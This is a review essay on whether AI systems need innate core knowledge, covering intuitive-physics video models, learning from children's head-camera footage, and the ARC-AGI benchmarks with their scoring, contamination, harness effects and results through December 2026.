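Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, uses the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, to argue for innate machinery. AlphaGo's developers had said that its successors learned from a blank slate, which Marcus considers overstated. The later programs used no human games, but their developers had supplied the rules of Go and a method of searching through possible moves.

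*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) bases the opposite view on the falling cost of computation. If computing power stayed constant, human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But within a few years much more computing power becomes available, and general methods that can use it perform better "by a large margin". This claim is about the long run, so built-in knowledge could still help when resources are limited. An infant's resources are limited in this way, because cheaper computing doesn't give a child more hours of experience.

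Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind replied to Lake's group in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017). They agreed that intelligent behaviour needs internal models of the world, but wanted machines to build those models themselves, with as little hand-engineering as possible. Five years later, Botvinick helped develop a program that learned physics but needed the locations of objects as input.

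### PLATO: learning physics from given objects

In *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) trained the program PLATO on 300,000 computer-generated two-second videos. The videos showed balls and blocks rolling, colliding, stacking up and falling into containers, but never the events used in the tests.

With each frame, PLATO receives a mask that marks which pixels belong to which object. One network turns each object into a code of 16 numbers. The masks stay in the same order throughout a video, so PLATO can match each object from one frame to the next. A second network predicts each object's next code from the objects' past codes and how the objects affect one another. PLATO starts with separate, trackable objects, but has to learn that they are solid and persist.

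For comparison, the researchers trained a model that described the whole scene with a single code of 128 numbers, as many as PLATO uses for eight objects. Its prediction network had about four million more parameters than PLATO's. The table shows how often each model's prediction error was higher for the impossible events (guessing would give 50%).

| Concept | PLATO | Model without objects |
|---|---|---|
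| Objects follow unbroken paths | 89% | 71% |
| A ball bounces off a block in the right direction | 73% | 69% |
| Objects are solid | 72% | 50% |
| Hidden objects persist | 68% | 51% |
| Objects keep their features | 66% | 49% |

The second model's results varied so much between training runs that only its score for unbroken paths was reliably above chance.

The comparison has a weakness, because only PLATO received masks showing where the objects were. PLATO may have done better because it processed objects separately, or because it had this extra information. Piloto and colleagues point to earlier work in which a model that had masks, but did not process the relations between objects, still failed. PLATO also showed no sign of any of the five concepts when its prediction network was untrained, so being supplied with objects was not enough by itself.

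PLATO still averaged 75% when its prediction network was trained on only 50,000 videos, or 28 hours of footage. PLATO had more training than those 28 hours suggest, because the network that encodes objects had already trained on all 300,000 videos, about 167 hours. The prediction network also went through its 50,000 videos more than 3,000 times, a total of over ten years of viewing.

The researchers then tested PLATO, without further training, on another group's videos, which had unfamiliar shapes such as rabbits and bowling pins. Some were versions of the 1985 rotating-screen experiment. PLATO was right on 79% of one set of these and 97% of another. It was also right on 77% of videos in which a ball either stopped at a partly hidden wall or turned up on the far side.

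Piloto and colleagues suggest that object codes make a network less likely to fit accidental details of its training scenes. In preliminary work, they trained both kinds of model on events much closer to the test events and informally observed that PLATO's advantage was considerably smaller. This suggests that built-in objects help most when the test differs most from the training.

Other programs have different amounts of knowledge built in. *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (2023) compares PLATO with ADEPT and Loci-Looped. ADEPT has a hand-written physics engine that makes objects persist by default, so it can't show whether a machine could learn permanence. Loci-Looped has a separate slot for each object, divided into where the object is and what it looks like. It is a better test of whether a machine could learn permanence, although its slots still build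 in the assumption that the world consists of objects.

### V-JEPA: no built-in objects

V-JEPA, Meta's video model, has no built-in object masks, object slots or physics engine. During training, the researchers hide large areas of the picture for the whole length of a video. An encoder network summarises what remains visible, and a predictor network learns to predict the summary the encoder would give of the hidden parts. The model can therefore ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flicker of leaves.

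This choice of what to predict seems to matter. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido and colleagues also tested a model that fills in missing pixels, and it did little better than an untrained network. V-JEPA therefore has a useful inductive bias, but it is a general one that is not specific to objects.

V-JEPA's score of 98% on IntPhys is hard to interpret because of the faint noise that gives away the impossible videos. It averaged 66% on GRASP, another set of computer-generated videos, and 62% on InfLevel. Results for a smaller version of V-JEPA show which concepts it picked up:

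| Test | Trained V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP: unsupported objects fall off a platform | 98% | 58% |
| GRASP: dropped objects fall | 75% | 55% |
| GRASP: hidden objects persist | 71% | 54% |
| InfLevel: hidden objects persist | 72% | 53% |

Training made no reliable difference on solidity, collisions or constant colour. The InfLevel result is the most convincing evidence that V-JEPA learned something about object permanence, because InfLevel uses filmed scenes and so avoids the flaw in IntPhys. Untrained networks did better than chance on parts of GRASP, which suggests that its videos also contain unintended cues.

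Some of the failures may have come from V-JEPA's short memory. InfLevel's tests of solidity and gravity begin by showing whether a container has a bottom, and a model that handles only three or four seconds at a time no longer has this information when the test depends on it. When Garrido and colleagues relabelled the videos so that the opening scene no longer mattered, V-JEPA's scores rose, but so did those of untrained networks, so the higher scores are poor evidence of an ability that short memory had hidden.

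The smallest training set contained 128 hours of tutorial videos, and the model trained on it still scored above 70% on every concept in IntPhys. The total amount of training was the same as for larger sets, so the model processed each clip about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of video. The kind of footage also mattered, since a model trained only on short clips of people handling things scored close to chance.

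Garrido and colleagues conclude that a machine can learn intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. A single clear success would prove this, but a high IntPhys score isn't one. The benchmark tests object permanence, yet V-JEPA 2's score rose from 84.2% to 88.7% after Xie and Alanwar trained it further on animations in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame.

### What the 2026 successors add

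In November 2026, Villar-Corrales and colleagues at Meta extended V-JEPA's approach to sound by training a single network, JEP-AV, on both video and audio. JEP-AV has no built-in concept of objects, but its designers put the two streams on a shared timeline and trained the network to predict the sound in each half-second from the picture, and the picture from the sound. This training builds in the assumption that simultaneous sights and sounds are related. On the IntPhys-X tasks that require matching the two, JEP-AV averaged 65.5%, level with the much more general Gemini-4 Argon and well below people.

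The group also used JEP-AV's representations in a program that plans routes through simulated spaces. When the goal was an image of a place nine seconds ahead, the program succeeded 39.6% of the time, while planners of another type succeeded at most 26.9% of the time. When the goal was a sound, the rates were 19.1% and 5.0%. Representations learned without built-in objects can therefore guide action, though not yet reliably.

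An infant's concept of object permanence is supposed to cover both moving and stationary objects, but Xie and Alanwar found that a model's handling of each depended heavily on what was hidden during training. They continued training V-JEPA 2 on natural video, hiding the same part of the picture throughout each clip. The model then kept track of a hidden moving ball for between 1.1 and 1.6 seconds, but not of a stationary one. When they added clips in which part of the picture disappeared midway, the model kept track of stationary balls but tended to treat moving ones as frozen where they were last visible.

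Teaching the concept directly worked quickly, but the new expectation was rigid. After 3,000 training steps, the model taught to expect a ball in an opening box did so in at least 85% of scenes with unfamiliar natural backgrounds. But in a test without boxes, it still filled in the ball along a hidden part of the path even when the end of the clip showed that the ball had gone. The chicks that grew up with teleporting objects showed similar rigidity.

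Xie and Alanwar also trained a model on an everyday case of object permanence, using clips of real hands closing over a coin. At first it predicted that a hand that had held a coin would still contain one when it opened, even if someone had visibly taken the coin away. More varied training removed this shortcut, and the model was right on all eight events in one set of new clips. But its IntPhys score became much worse, at 27% and 31% in two training runs, far below chance.

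*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) takes the same approach on a larger scale, using a large collection of three-dimensional training scenes based on psychologists' tests of permanence and solidity. Such a curriculum is a middle option between building a concept in and leaving the machine to discover it, because it puts the researchers' knowledge of infant concepts into the training data instead of the program.

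### Learning from what a child sees

Internet videos differ from an infant's experience because adults choose what to film and cut out the dull parts. Several groups have therefore trained networks on video from cameras that young children wore on their heads.

In 2024, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained neural networks on about 200 hours of video from a single child, with no labels and no built-in assumptions about objects. The networks learned broad categories of things, and the best of them did, on average, about 70% as well as a strong network trained on a standard collection of photographs. In the same year, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child, pairing frames with a transcript of what adults said at the time. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The transcript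 had already divided the speech into words, which a child has to do alone.

In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood made a similar comparison with newborn chicks. They simulated what a chick would see in a chamber with a single object, and used the images to train vision transformers, which are general-purpose image networks with few built-in assumptions about pictures. Like the chicks, the networks learned to recognise the object from new angles. However, the training method had a simple bias towards continuity, because it treated images close together in time as views of the same thing.

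All three studies concern recognising or naming things. They show that general learning can extract a lot from a small, repetitive supply of images, but they don't test whether the network represents a hidden object as still existing.

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* reports a direct test of physics understanding in V-JEPA, trained on 472 hours of video from three children who wore a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2, the score expected from guessing. A version of V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 1.7 million hours of varied video scored only 52%. The test was too hard for all the models, so it can't show whether children's video is better or worse than other footage. The researchers suggest that a child may also need to act and feel the results, which a camera does not record.

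Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, had much more success by changing the learning task. Their model, BabyZWM, receives one complete video frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest. The complete frame shows what everything looks like, so the model uses the visible patches of the later frame mainly to work out how things have moved.

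To find objects, the researchers have the trained model predict what would happen if one small patch moved. Whatever moves with the patch counts as part of the same object. Kellman and Spelke's four-month-olds relied on a similar cue when they treated two rod ends that moved together as one rod. Trained on 868 hours of video from 34 children, BabyZWM found objects about as well as several programs trained on human-drawn outlines. It also came close to 100% on most tests of short interactions between a hand and one or two objects, such as whether an object holds together when the hand moves it. The original V-JEPA 2 did equally well on these tests, but the version Aw and colleagues trained on the same children's video did not.

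A version of BabyZWM trained on 132 hours of video from one child did about as well on most tasks. Another version did too, even though it was trained on that child's videos only once, roughly in the order they were recorded. BabyZWM therefore doesn't depend on the thousands of repetitions that PLATO and V-JEPA had.

These tests are easier than they sound. The researchers showed the model where the hand would end up, and counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was. The model compares only two frames, so it can't be tested on remembering hidden objects. The test questions also contain some built-in knowledge, because the procedure for finding objects assumes that an object is whatever moves together.

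Aw and colleagues accept this last point. They describe their model as a compromise between Sutton's view and nativism, in which the network's design, its learning method and the procedures for questioning it are innate, but its knowledge of the world comes from experience. They suggest that these innate parts would be compact enough for genes to specify. Their work challenges the view that infants need many innate concepts, but it doesn't show that infants learn the same way.

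### Learning one concept before another

A concept could also speed up learning if the machine acquires it first. Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, tested this with a version of Woodward's experiment on reaching. A cartoon actor goes to one of two objects, the objects swap places, and a network has to predict the actor's next move. Living actors, such as a girl, go to the same object again, while inanimate ones, such as a book, return to the same place.

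Treger and Ullman gave one network an extra label saying whether the actor was animate, with no information about what the label meant. After 320 training examples, this network predicted perfectly, while one without the label reached about 80%. When tested with new actors after some retraining, they scored 100% and 65% respectively.

The label makes the task much easier, so these results show little about how a machine would acquire the concept. To test this, another experiment added two opening frames in which animate actors move by themselves and inanimate ones stay still. One network learned to classify actors as animate or inanimate from 320 examples, then learned the prediction task from another 640, and scored close to 100%. A second network received the same kind of information all at once and reached about 60% with 640 examples, 74% with twice as many and 85% with the largest set.

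Splitting the task into two lessons clearly reduced the amount of training data needed. But the researchers chose animacy as the first lesson because they knew it determined the answer. To show that infant concepts are especially useful, they would need to compare animacy with other first lessons and test it on tasks they hadn't designed around it.

Treger and Ullman also tested eight multimodal models and 200 adults on videos of this kind. The adults were right 75% of the time about animate actors and 81% about inanimate ones. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, from early 2026, scored 85% and 88%. Developers don't normally train such models on animacy separately first, so this result suggests that doing so isn't necessary when data are plentiful. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37% and 94%. This gap, which an average would hide, suggests that the model usually answered as if actors would repeat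 their paths, whether or not they were animate.

### Comparing hours of experience

The table compares the amount of distinct visual experience behind some of these results. The infant figure assumes 8 to 10 waking hours a day.

| Learner | Distinct experience | Repetition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO | 28 hours for motion, 167 for encoding objects | Over 3,000 passes for motion | 75% average on five concepts |
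| V-JEPA, smallest training set | 128 hours | About 2,000 passes | Over 70% on each IntPhys concept |
| BabyZWM, one child's video | 132 hours | One pass was enough | Near 100% on most short interactions |
| V-JEPA, three children's video | 472 hours | Many passes | 50% on IntPhys 2 |
| Infant of three and a half months | About 850 to 1,050 hours | Unknown | Fast habituators looked longer when a hidden box seemed to vanish |
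| Newborn of three days | Under 72 hours, mostly asleep | Unknown | Saw a partly hidden moving rod as one object |

The hours in the table are not equivalent. PLATO's videos show several collisions or falls in two seconds, while an infant may spend an hour looking at a ceiling. Infants also hear and touch things and choose where to look. The tests differ in difficulty, and the infant results are averages across groups. The table is therefore not a basis for ranking the learners by efficiency. It does show that some machines learn parts of intuitive physics from fewer distinct hours than a young infant has had, so a lack of data alone doesn't explain why others fail.

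### Need, efficiency and sufficiency

The evidence so far suggests that machines can learn something about object permanence without a built-in concept of objects. V-JEPA learned enough to score 72% on filmed scenes, although a dependable concept would produce a much higher score. The failure of a particular model doesn't show that built-in concepts are necessary, because a different learning task or better footage might succeed. BabyZWM, for example, succeeded where V-JEPA 2 had failed with the same children's video.

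The evidence that structure makes learning more efficient is stronger. PLATO's objects, BabyZWM's focus on motion and Treger and Ullman's early lesson in animacy all improved learning from limited data. Only PLATO's objects closely match one of Spelke's systems, and PLATO was given masks that marked out each object, which infants have to work out from what they see. A better experiment would train two versions of one network on the same child's video, one with a bias towards objects and one without, and test both on increasingly unfamiliar events. Neither version would be given masks.

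No experiment described here shows that either approach is enough to produce an infant's full range of expectations. PLATO's built-in objects gave it no knowledge of physics before training, and models trained on general video still have large gaps in their handling of solidity and memory. A machine's lack of built-in concepts is therefore a poor reason to dismiss its benchmark score, since it may have learned those concepts in training. Testing it on events unlike those in its training would show whether it has learned them well enough to generalise.

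## The ARC-AGI benchmarks, built on core knowledge, and their results from 2019 to 2026

Chollet published his first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. There are no instructions, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

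### How the still grids use core knowledge

The small puzzle below works in the same way. B is a blue cell and a dot is black background.

```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
B B . . . B .      . B . . . . .      . . . B . . .
B B . . . . .      . B . . B B .      . . . B . . .
B . . B . . .      . . . . B B .      B . . . . B B
. . . B . . .      B . . . . B B      . . . . . B B
. . . . . . .      . . . . . . .      . . . . . B B
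```

In each example's output, one shape has turned red and nothing else has changed. The red shape is the five-cell one on the left in example 1 and the six-cell one on the right in example 2.

A person solving this first sees touching blue cells as a single object, which reduces 35 cells to three shapes. This is objectness, the assumption that a scene divides into bounded things that hold together, persist and act on contact. The person then looks for what the red shapes have in common. Being furthest left explains example 1 but not example 2, where the furthest-left shape is a single cell. Having the most cells explains both, and noticing that takes a sense of number. The answer is to turn the six-cell block in the test grid red.

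The rule "turn a shape red if it contains a two-by-two square" also fits. It gives the same answer on the test, so a program that used it would get full marks without finding the rule about size.

Other puzzles require people to complete a partly covered shape, or to slide a shape until it touches another. Geometry appears as symmetry, rotation and the difference between inside and outside. Agentness, the assumption that some things act by themselves to reach goals, is harder to show in a still picture, so Chollet included pairs that look like the start and end of a purposeful action, such as a line that turns at obstacles on its way to a target.

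Solvers must pick out the objects in these grids by colour and contact alone, because the grids are still. Young infants need motion to tell touching objects apart, so the puzzles assume ways of grouping that people develop after the first months of life. This fits the ARC Prize Foundation's loose definition of core knowledge, but not Spelke's stricter one.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static grids with games such as ls20, played on a screen of 64 by 64 cells. People get no instructions, and the standard prompt for models states only that they are playing a game and should win.

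The designers limit the games to objectness, agentness, basic geometry and basic physics, such as gravity and bouncing. Number is no longer on the list. They ban numerals, letters, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". The ban on pictures removes a kind of help that people had in the platform game that Dubey and colleagues redrew, where they could tell what to do from pictures of a key and a door.

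It doesn't remove everything people have learned. In ls20 the player has three lives and a bar that gets shorter with each move. Banwait's software identifies these by looking for repeated icons and long bars at the edge of the screen, where video games usually put them. An adult who has played such games will probably recognise both, but an infant with only core knowledge would not.

The designers check that the games are new by comparing the programs needed to solve them. If one program that solves two games is at most half as long as two separate programs combined, the games are probably too similar.

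The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games, with ten people trying each game. It considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of the ten finished every level. When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all.

### How RHAE works

ARC-AGI-3's score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For each level an agent finishes, the basic calculation is:

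level score = (human baseline ÷ agent's actions)²

The baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players who finished the level. If the number of finishers is even, the foundation uses the higher of the two middle counts. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 actions scores (10/20)², or 25%. One that takes 100 actions would score (10/100)², or 1%, but this case is mostly theoretical because official tests stop a model once it has used five times the human median.

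An agent can earn slightly more than full marks on a level by beating the baseline, but a game's total can't exceed 100%. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, their weights run from 1 to 5, so an agent that finishes only the first three at the human pace scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%.

Most people would not score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Someone who takes 1.4 times as many actions as the baseline gets about half the points, and an unfinished level earns nothing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

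RHAE counts only moves made in the game. Reasoning for an hour before a move does not lower a model's score, and neither does using what it learned in pretraining. In terms of Chollet's formula, RHAE measures part of a system's experience and leaves out its priors. A high score shows that a system learned the games from few moves, but not how much relevant knowledge it started with.

### Scores from 2020 to December 2026

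The winner of the first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did much worse. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that they went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024.

Two methods then raised scores sharply. In the 2024 competition, a team reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model keeps adjusting its parameters on the examples in the test puzzles. That December, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

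ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but longer chains of rules. People took an average of about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The winner of that year's competition scored 24%. In the results of 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's winning system scored 91.25% on the private puzzles (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Three other teams passed 85%. Among commercial models, ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra highest on ARC-AGI-2, with 95.8%.

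Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster still. In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and later that month ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for the model of that name. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning. According to ARC Prize, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Faisal reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with such software, while Claude Fable 5.2 led under standard conditions with 81.2%.

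### Practice on similar puzzles

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. The designers of ARC-AGI-1 and 2 tried to prevent it by keeping the official test puzzles private and making each puzzle different. The foundation now thinks these measures were not enough. The private puzzles were similar in kind to the public ones, so a model could be trained on millions of similar puzzles that it had generated and solved itself. The foundation believes something like this has happened with leading models, "either incidentally or intentionally".

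Its main published evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gave the model puzzles as tables of numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI's software assigns to those numbers.

Gemini must have seen ARC-AGI material in training, which isn't surprising because the public puzzles and the code for displaying them have been online since 2019. This doesn't show that Gemini had practised on millions of similar puzzles, or how much any practice raised its score. Chollet disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, whereas the people the foundation tested had no such practice.

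A comparison between benchmarks gives a rough idea of how narrow a high score can be. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 assume nearly the same priors, yet ARC Prize lists several models with very different results on the two:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 61.4% | 10.1% |

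The gap shows that skill at still-grid puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at new games. A general ability to work out new rules might be expected to carry over more than this, but the games also require exploration, long memory and choosing a goal, and wasted moves lower the score. The gap therefore can't show whether the grid scores came from practice.

Right answers can also come from the wrong rule, as in the puzzle about red shapes. Mitchell's group found that about 30% of reasoning models' correct grids, and about 10% of people's, came from unintended rules. This is better evidence than the colour code that scores overstate models' ability, because it concerns how models solved particular puzzles. It implies that the scores are moderately inflated but still informative.

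Scores on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 mean little, because the foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. A tailored strategy can also transfer badly. Duke University software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but with the same software the model still scored zero on another game, BP35.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe software that has a model decide which parts of the screen are objects, write the game's rules as a program and plan with that program. When a game's score was low, they reran it with another model or setting and kept the better result. The 99% score on public games is therefore weak evidence that the system is good at new games, though it may well be.

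### What a model is allowed to remember

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the plans it had been following.

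OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. It still received every frame as text, so the improvement came from memory, not from a clearer view of the board.

Later models show the same effect. The table gives their scores on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games.

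| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize's list of results doesn't name the harness behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was presumably one of this kind. The choice of harness also changes the order of the models, since Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in one column and behind it in the other.

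Memory also mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every effort level from medium to maximum. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

The article's title is overstated. The software that preserves reasoning contains no strategy for the games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with much the same software on easier games. Most of the difference between that score and Astra's 99.9% must therefore come from the model. The article does establish that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% are not comparable, because the two models played under different conditions.

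ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that every company's model should face the same conditions. This reply to OpenAI, which appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, is reasonable for ranking models but weaker for comparing them with people. Human testers could remember their thinking and plans from one move to the next, so the harness that preserves reasoning is fairer for that comparison, and the standard scores are too low.

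This also casts doubt on the scores from March. Models that scored below 1% had the same handicap, so their scores reflected both weak play and a lack of memory. The handicap doesn't fully explain the low scores, because GPT-5.6 Sol was still below the average human tester in July with its memory intact.

### Whether models can see the board

Banwait argues that perception is the main obstacle. The evidence includes the single trial that compared a table with a picture on ls20, and a larger test of nine ways to describe a game's opening screen, scored against a 28-point answer key written in advance. A plain list of cells, colours and connected regions earned 3 points. A description that included a guess about each object's purpose and a move to test each guess earned 20. Adding geometric facts, such as which objects the player could reach and which shapes matched when rotated, raised this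 to 25.

The jump from 3 to 25 is large, but the rubric seems to grade how much useful information a description contains, not how well a model plays with it. The increase shows that a model given a table of cells has to infer nearly everything a person sees at a glance. On 23 other games, the geometric facts remained accurate, but guesses about the objects' purposes were right between 6% and 50% of the time.

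Whole games give a better idea of the practical effect. Banwait's agent scored 59.4% on the public games without the description and 63.5% with it. The four-point gain, from one run of each kind, is hard to reconcile with the claim that perception determines the score. The gain may be small because the agent could write its own programs to analyse the grid, and so could recover some of the same facts without the description.

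In another trial, Gemini played a harder level of ls20 from screenshots and used up its moves on objects that did nothing. With a written explanation of the objects and rules, it finished in six moves. Banwait takes this to show that the model could already plan and had only misread the scene. But the explanation also supplied the rules, and finding the rules is much of what ARC-AGI-3 tests.

Results from the 2026 competition point to other obstacles too. Banwait's agent scored 16.53% on the competition's hidden games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56% with a version of the same open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the same type of processor and the same nine-hour limit. Frieder's agents test ideas about a game with short bursts of moves and keep files of the rules they have confirmed or ruled out. Some of the model's weights also came from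 reinforcement learning on recorded play. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many choices.

Misread grids caused most failures in some static puzzles, but in the games, poor memory can lower a score at least as much as misreading. In both cases, a low score can understate how well a model reasons.

### Solvers with little or no pretraining

A few systems attempt the puzzles without having read the internet first. They give some idea of which priors the puzzles really need.

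CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, uses no pretraining. It starts a new, small network for each puzzle and adjusts it to describe that puzzle's grids as briefly as possible. The description also fills in the missing grid, which CompressARC submits as its answer. *ARC Prize 2025* reports scores of about 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1, depending on the set of puzzles, and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, from scratch on ARC puzzles alone. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network learned from the training puzzles and the worked examples in the test puzzles, but did not see the test answers. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports a more recent model, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the competition's public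 leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That model has 76 million parameters, compared with 176 billion in Frieder's.

Nobody gave these two networks a concept of an object or an agent, but their designs include general assumptions about geometry and colour. CompressARC treats rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of a puzzle as equivalent. Vakde's network receives each cell's position in two dimensions, so it doesn't have to learn that a grid is two-dimensional. These assumptions cover far less than Spelke's six systems.

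A network can learn much of the rest from the puzzles themselves. Vakde says that every concept needed in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. A network can therefore learn something that works like "fill the enclosed area" from about a thousand puzzles, without any experience of real objects. People who solve the evaluation puzzles without studying the training set must already know those concepts.

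*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that has no neural network and searches for short rules using hand-written detectors based on core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that had won in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, so each system solved some puzzles the other could not.

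Hand-coded core knowledge can evidently help solve puzzles with very few resources. The 76-million-parameter network's result suggests that learning from puzzles can help as much or more, though the two results come from different sets of puzzles and aren't strictly comparable.

These results weaken the claim that a machine must have core knowledge to do well on a test built around it, and they make a modest score on ARC-AGI-1 poor evidence that a system has core knowledge. But both CompressARC and Vakde's network did far worse on ARC-AGI-2, where puzzles combine several rules. What they learned seems to have been enough for simple rules but much less useful for combinations.

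Something similar happened with the games. A small network that learned during play which actions would change the screen won a preview competition in 2025. It scored 12.58% on hidden games, far above the leading language models' scores at the March 2026 launch, although the games were different. It succeeded largely by trying a great many actions, and the foundation later required that random play almost never solve a level beyond the first.

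### Domain knowledge and open problems in mathematics

In spring 2026 the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and the field provides an exact check on whether an answer is right. The foundation concluded that such models remain "bound to task-specific training", and that human reasoning is not bound by knowledge in this way.

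Within months, models were solving problems whose answers could not have been in their training data. GPT-5.6 Sol settled the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns networks of points and lines that stay connected when any one line is removed. The conjecture is that every such network has a set of loops that covers each line exactly twice. In November Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. OpenAI produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves under an outside force.

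Open problems are the best protection against one kind of contamination, because a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written. In Chollet's terms, the model's generalisation was strong, because a large part of the solution was missing from everything it had seen. The claim that language models only retrieve and recombine familiar answers can now be true only if "recombine" includes much of what mathematicians do.

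The proofs don't contradict the foundation's more careful claim. Mathematics meets both the claim's conditions, since models have been trained on a vast amount of it and a computer can check a formal proof. The proofs therefore don't show that a model could do as well in a field with few texts and no clear test of success.

These results also reveal little about efficiency. A model may try a huge number of failed arguments before it finds one that works, whereas Chollet's measure gives more credit to a system that needs less experience. Some models also did not work alone. Because Alpöge had a part in the Riemann proof, it is hard to tell how much of the generalisation was Claude's.

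The contrast with human reasoning is also overstated. Human reasoning clearly depends on knowledge, though it may depend less on knowledge of the particular field than a model's does. People need years of study to prove theorems about prime numbers, and a simple platform game became far harder for them when its screen was redrawn so that their knowledge no longer helped.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 test the foundation's claim more directly, because the designers built the games to be unfamiliar. ARC Prize found that the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and used its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. This looks like learning during the game, but a model trained on thousands of invented games might do the same, and it would then meet the foundation's condition of knowing the field well. Without the training data, outsiders can't tell how much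 of Astra's ability to model new games came from such training.

GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the risk of treating either mathematical results or game scores as a general measure. By July 2026 it had settled a famous conjecture, but it was scoring 7.8% on games that members of the public finished in a median of about eight minutes. The harness explains part of this gap. Even with its memory restored, though, the model was much better at advanced mathematics than at working out a new game, which would be very strange in a person.

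According to Faisal, the foundation believed in December that leading models can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. It linked the recent proofs to the abilities ARC-AGI-3 tests: finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. Its emphasis has changed considerably since the spring, when it stressed knowledge of a field as the limit on models. It now stresses the ability to come up with new ideas.

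### Private games and ARC-AGI-4

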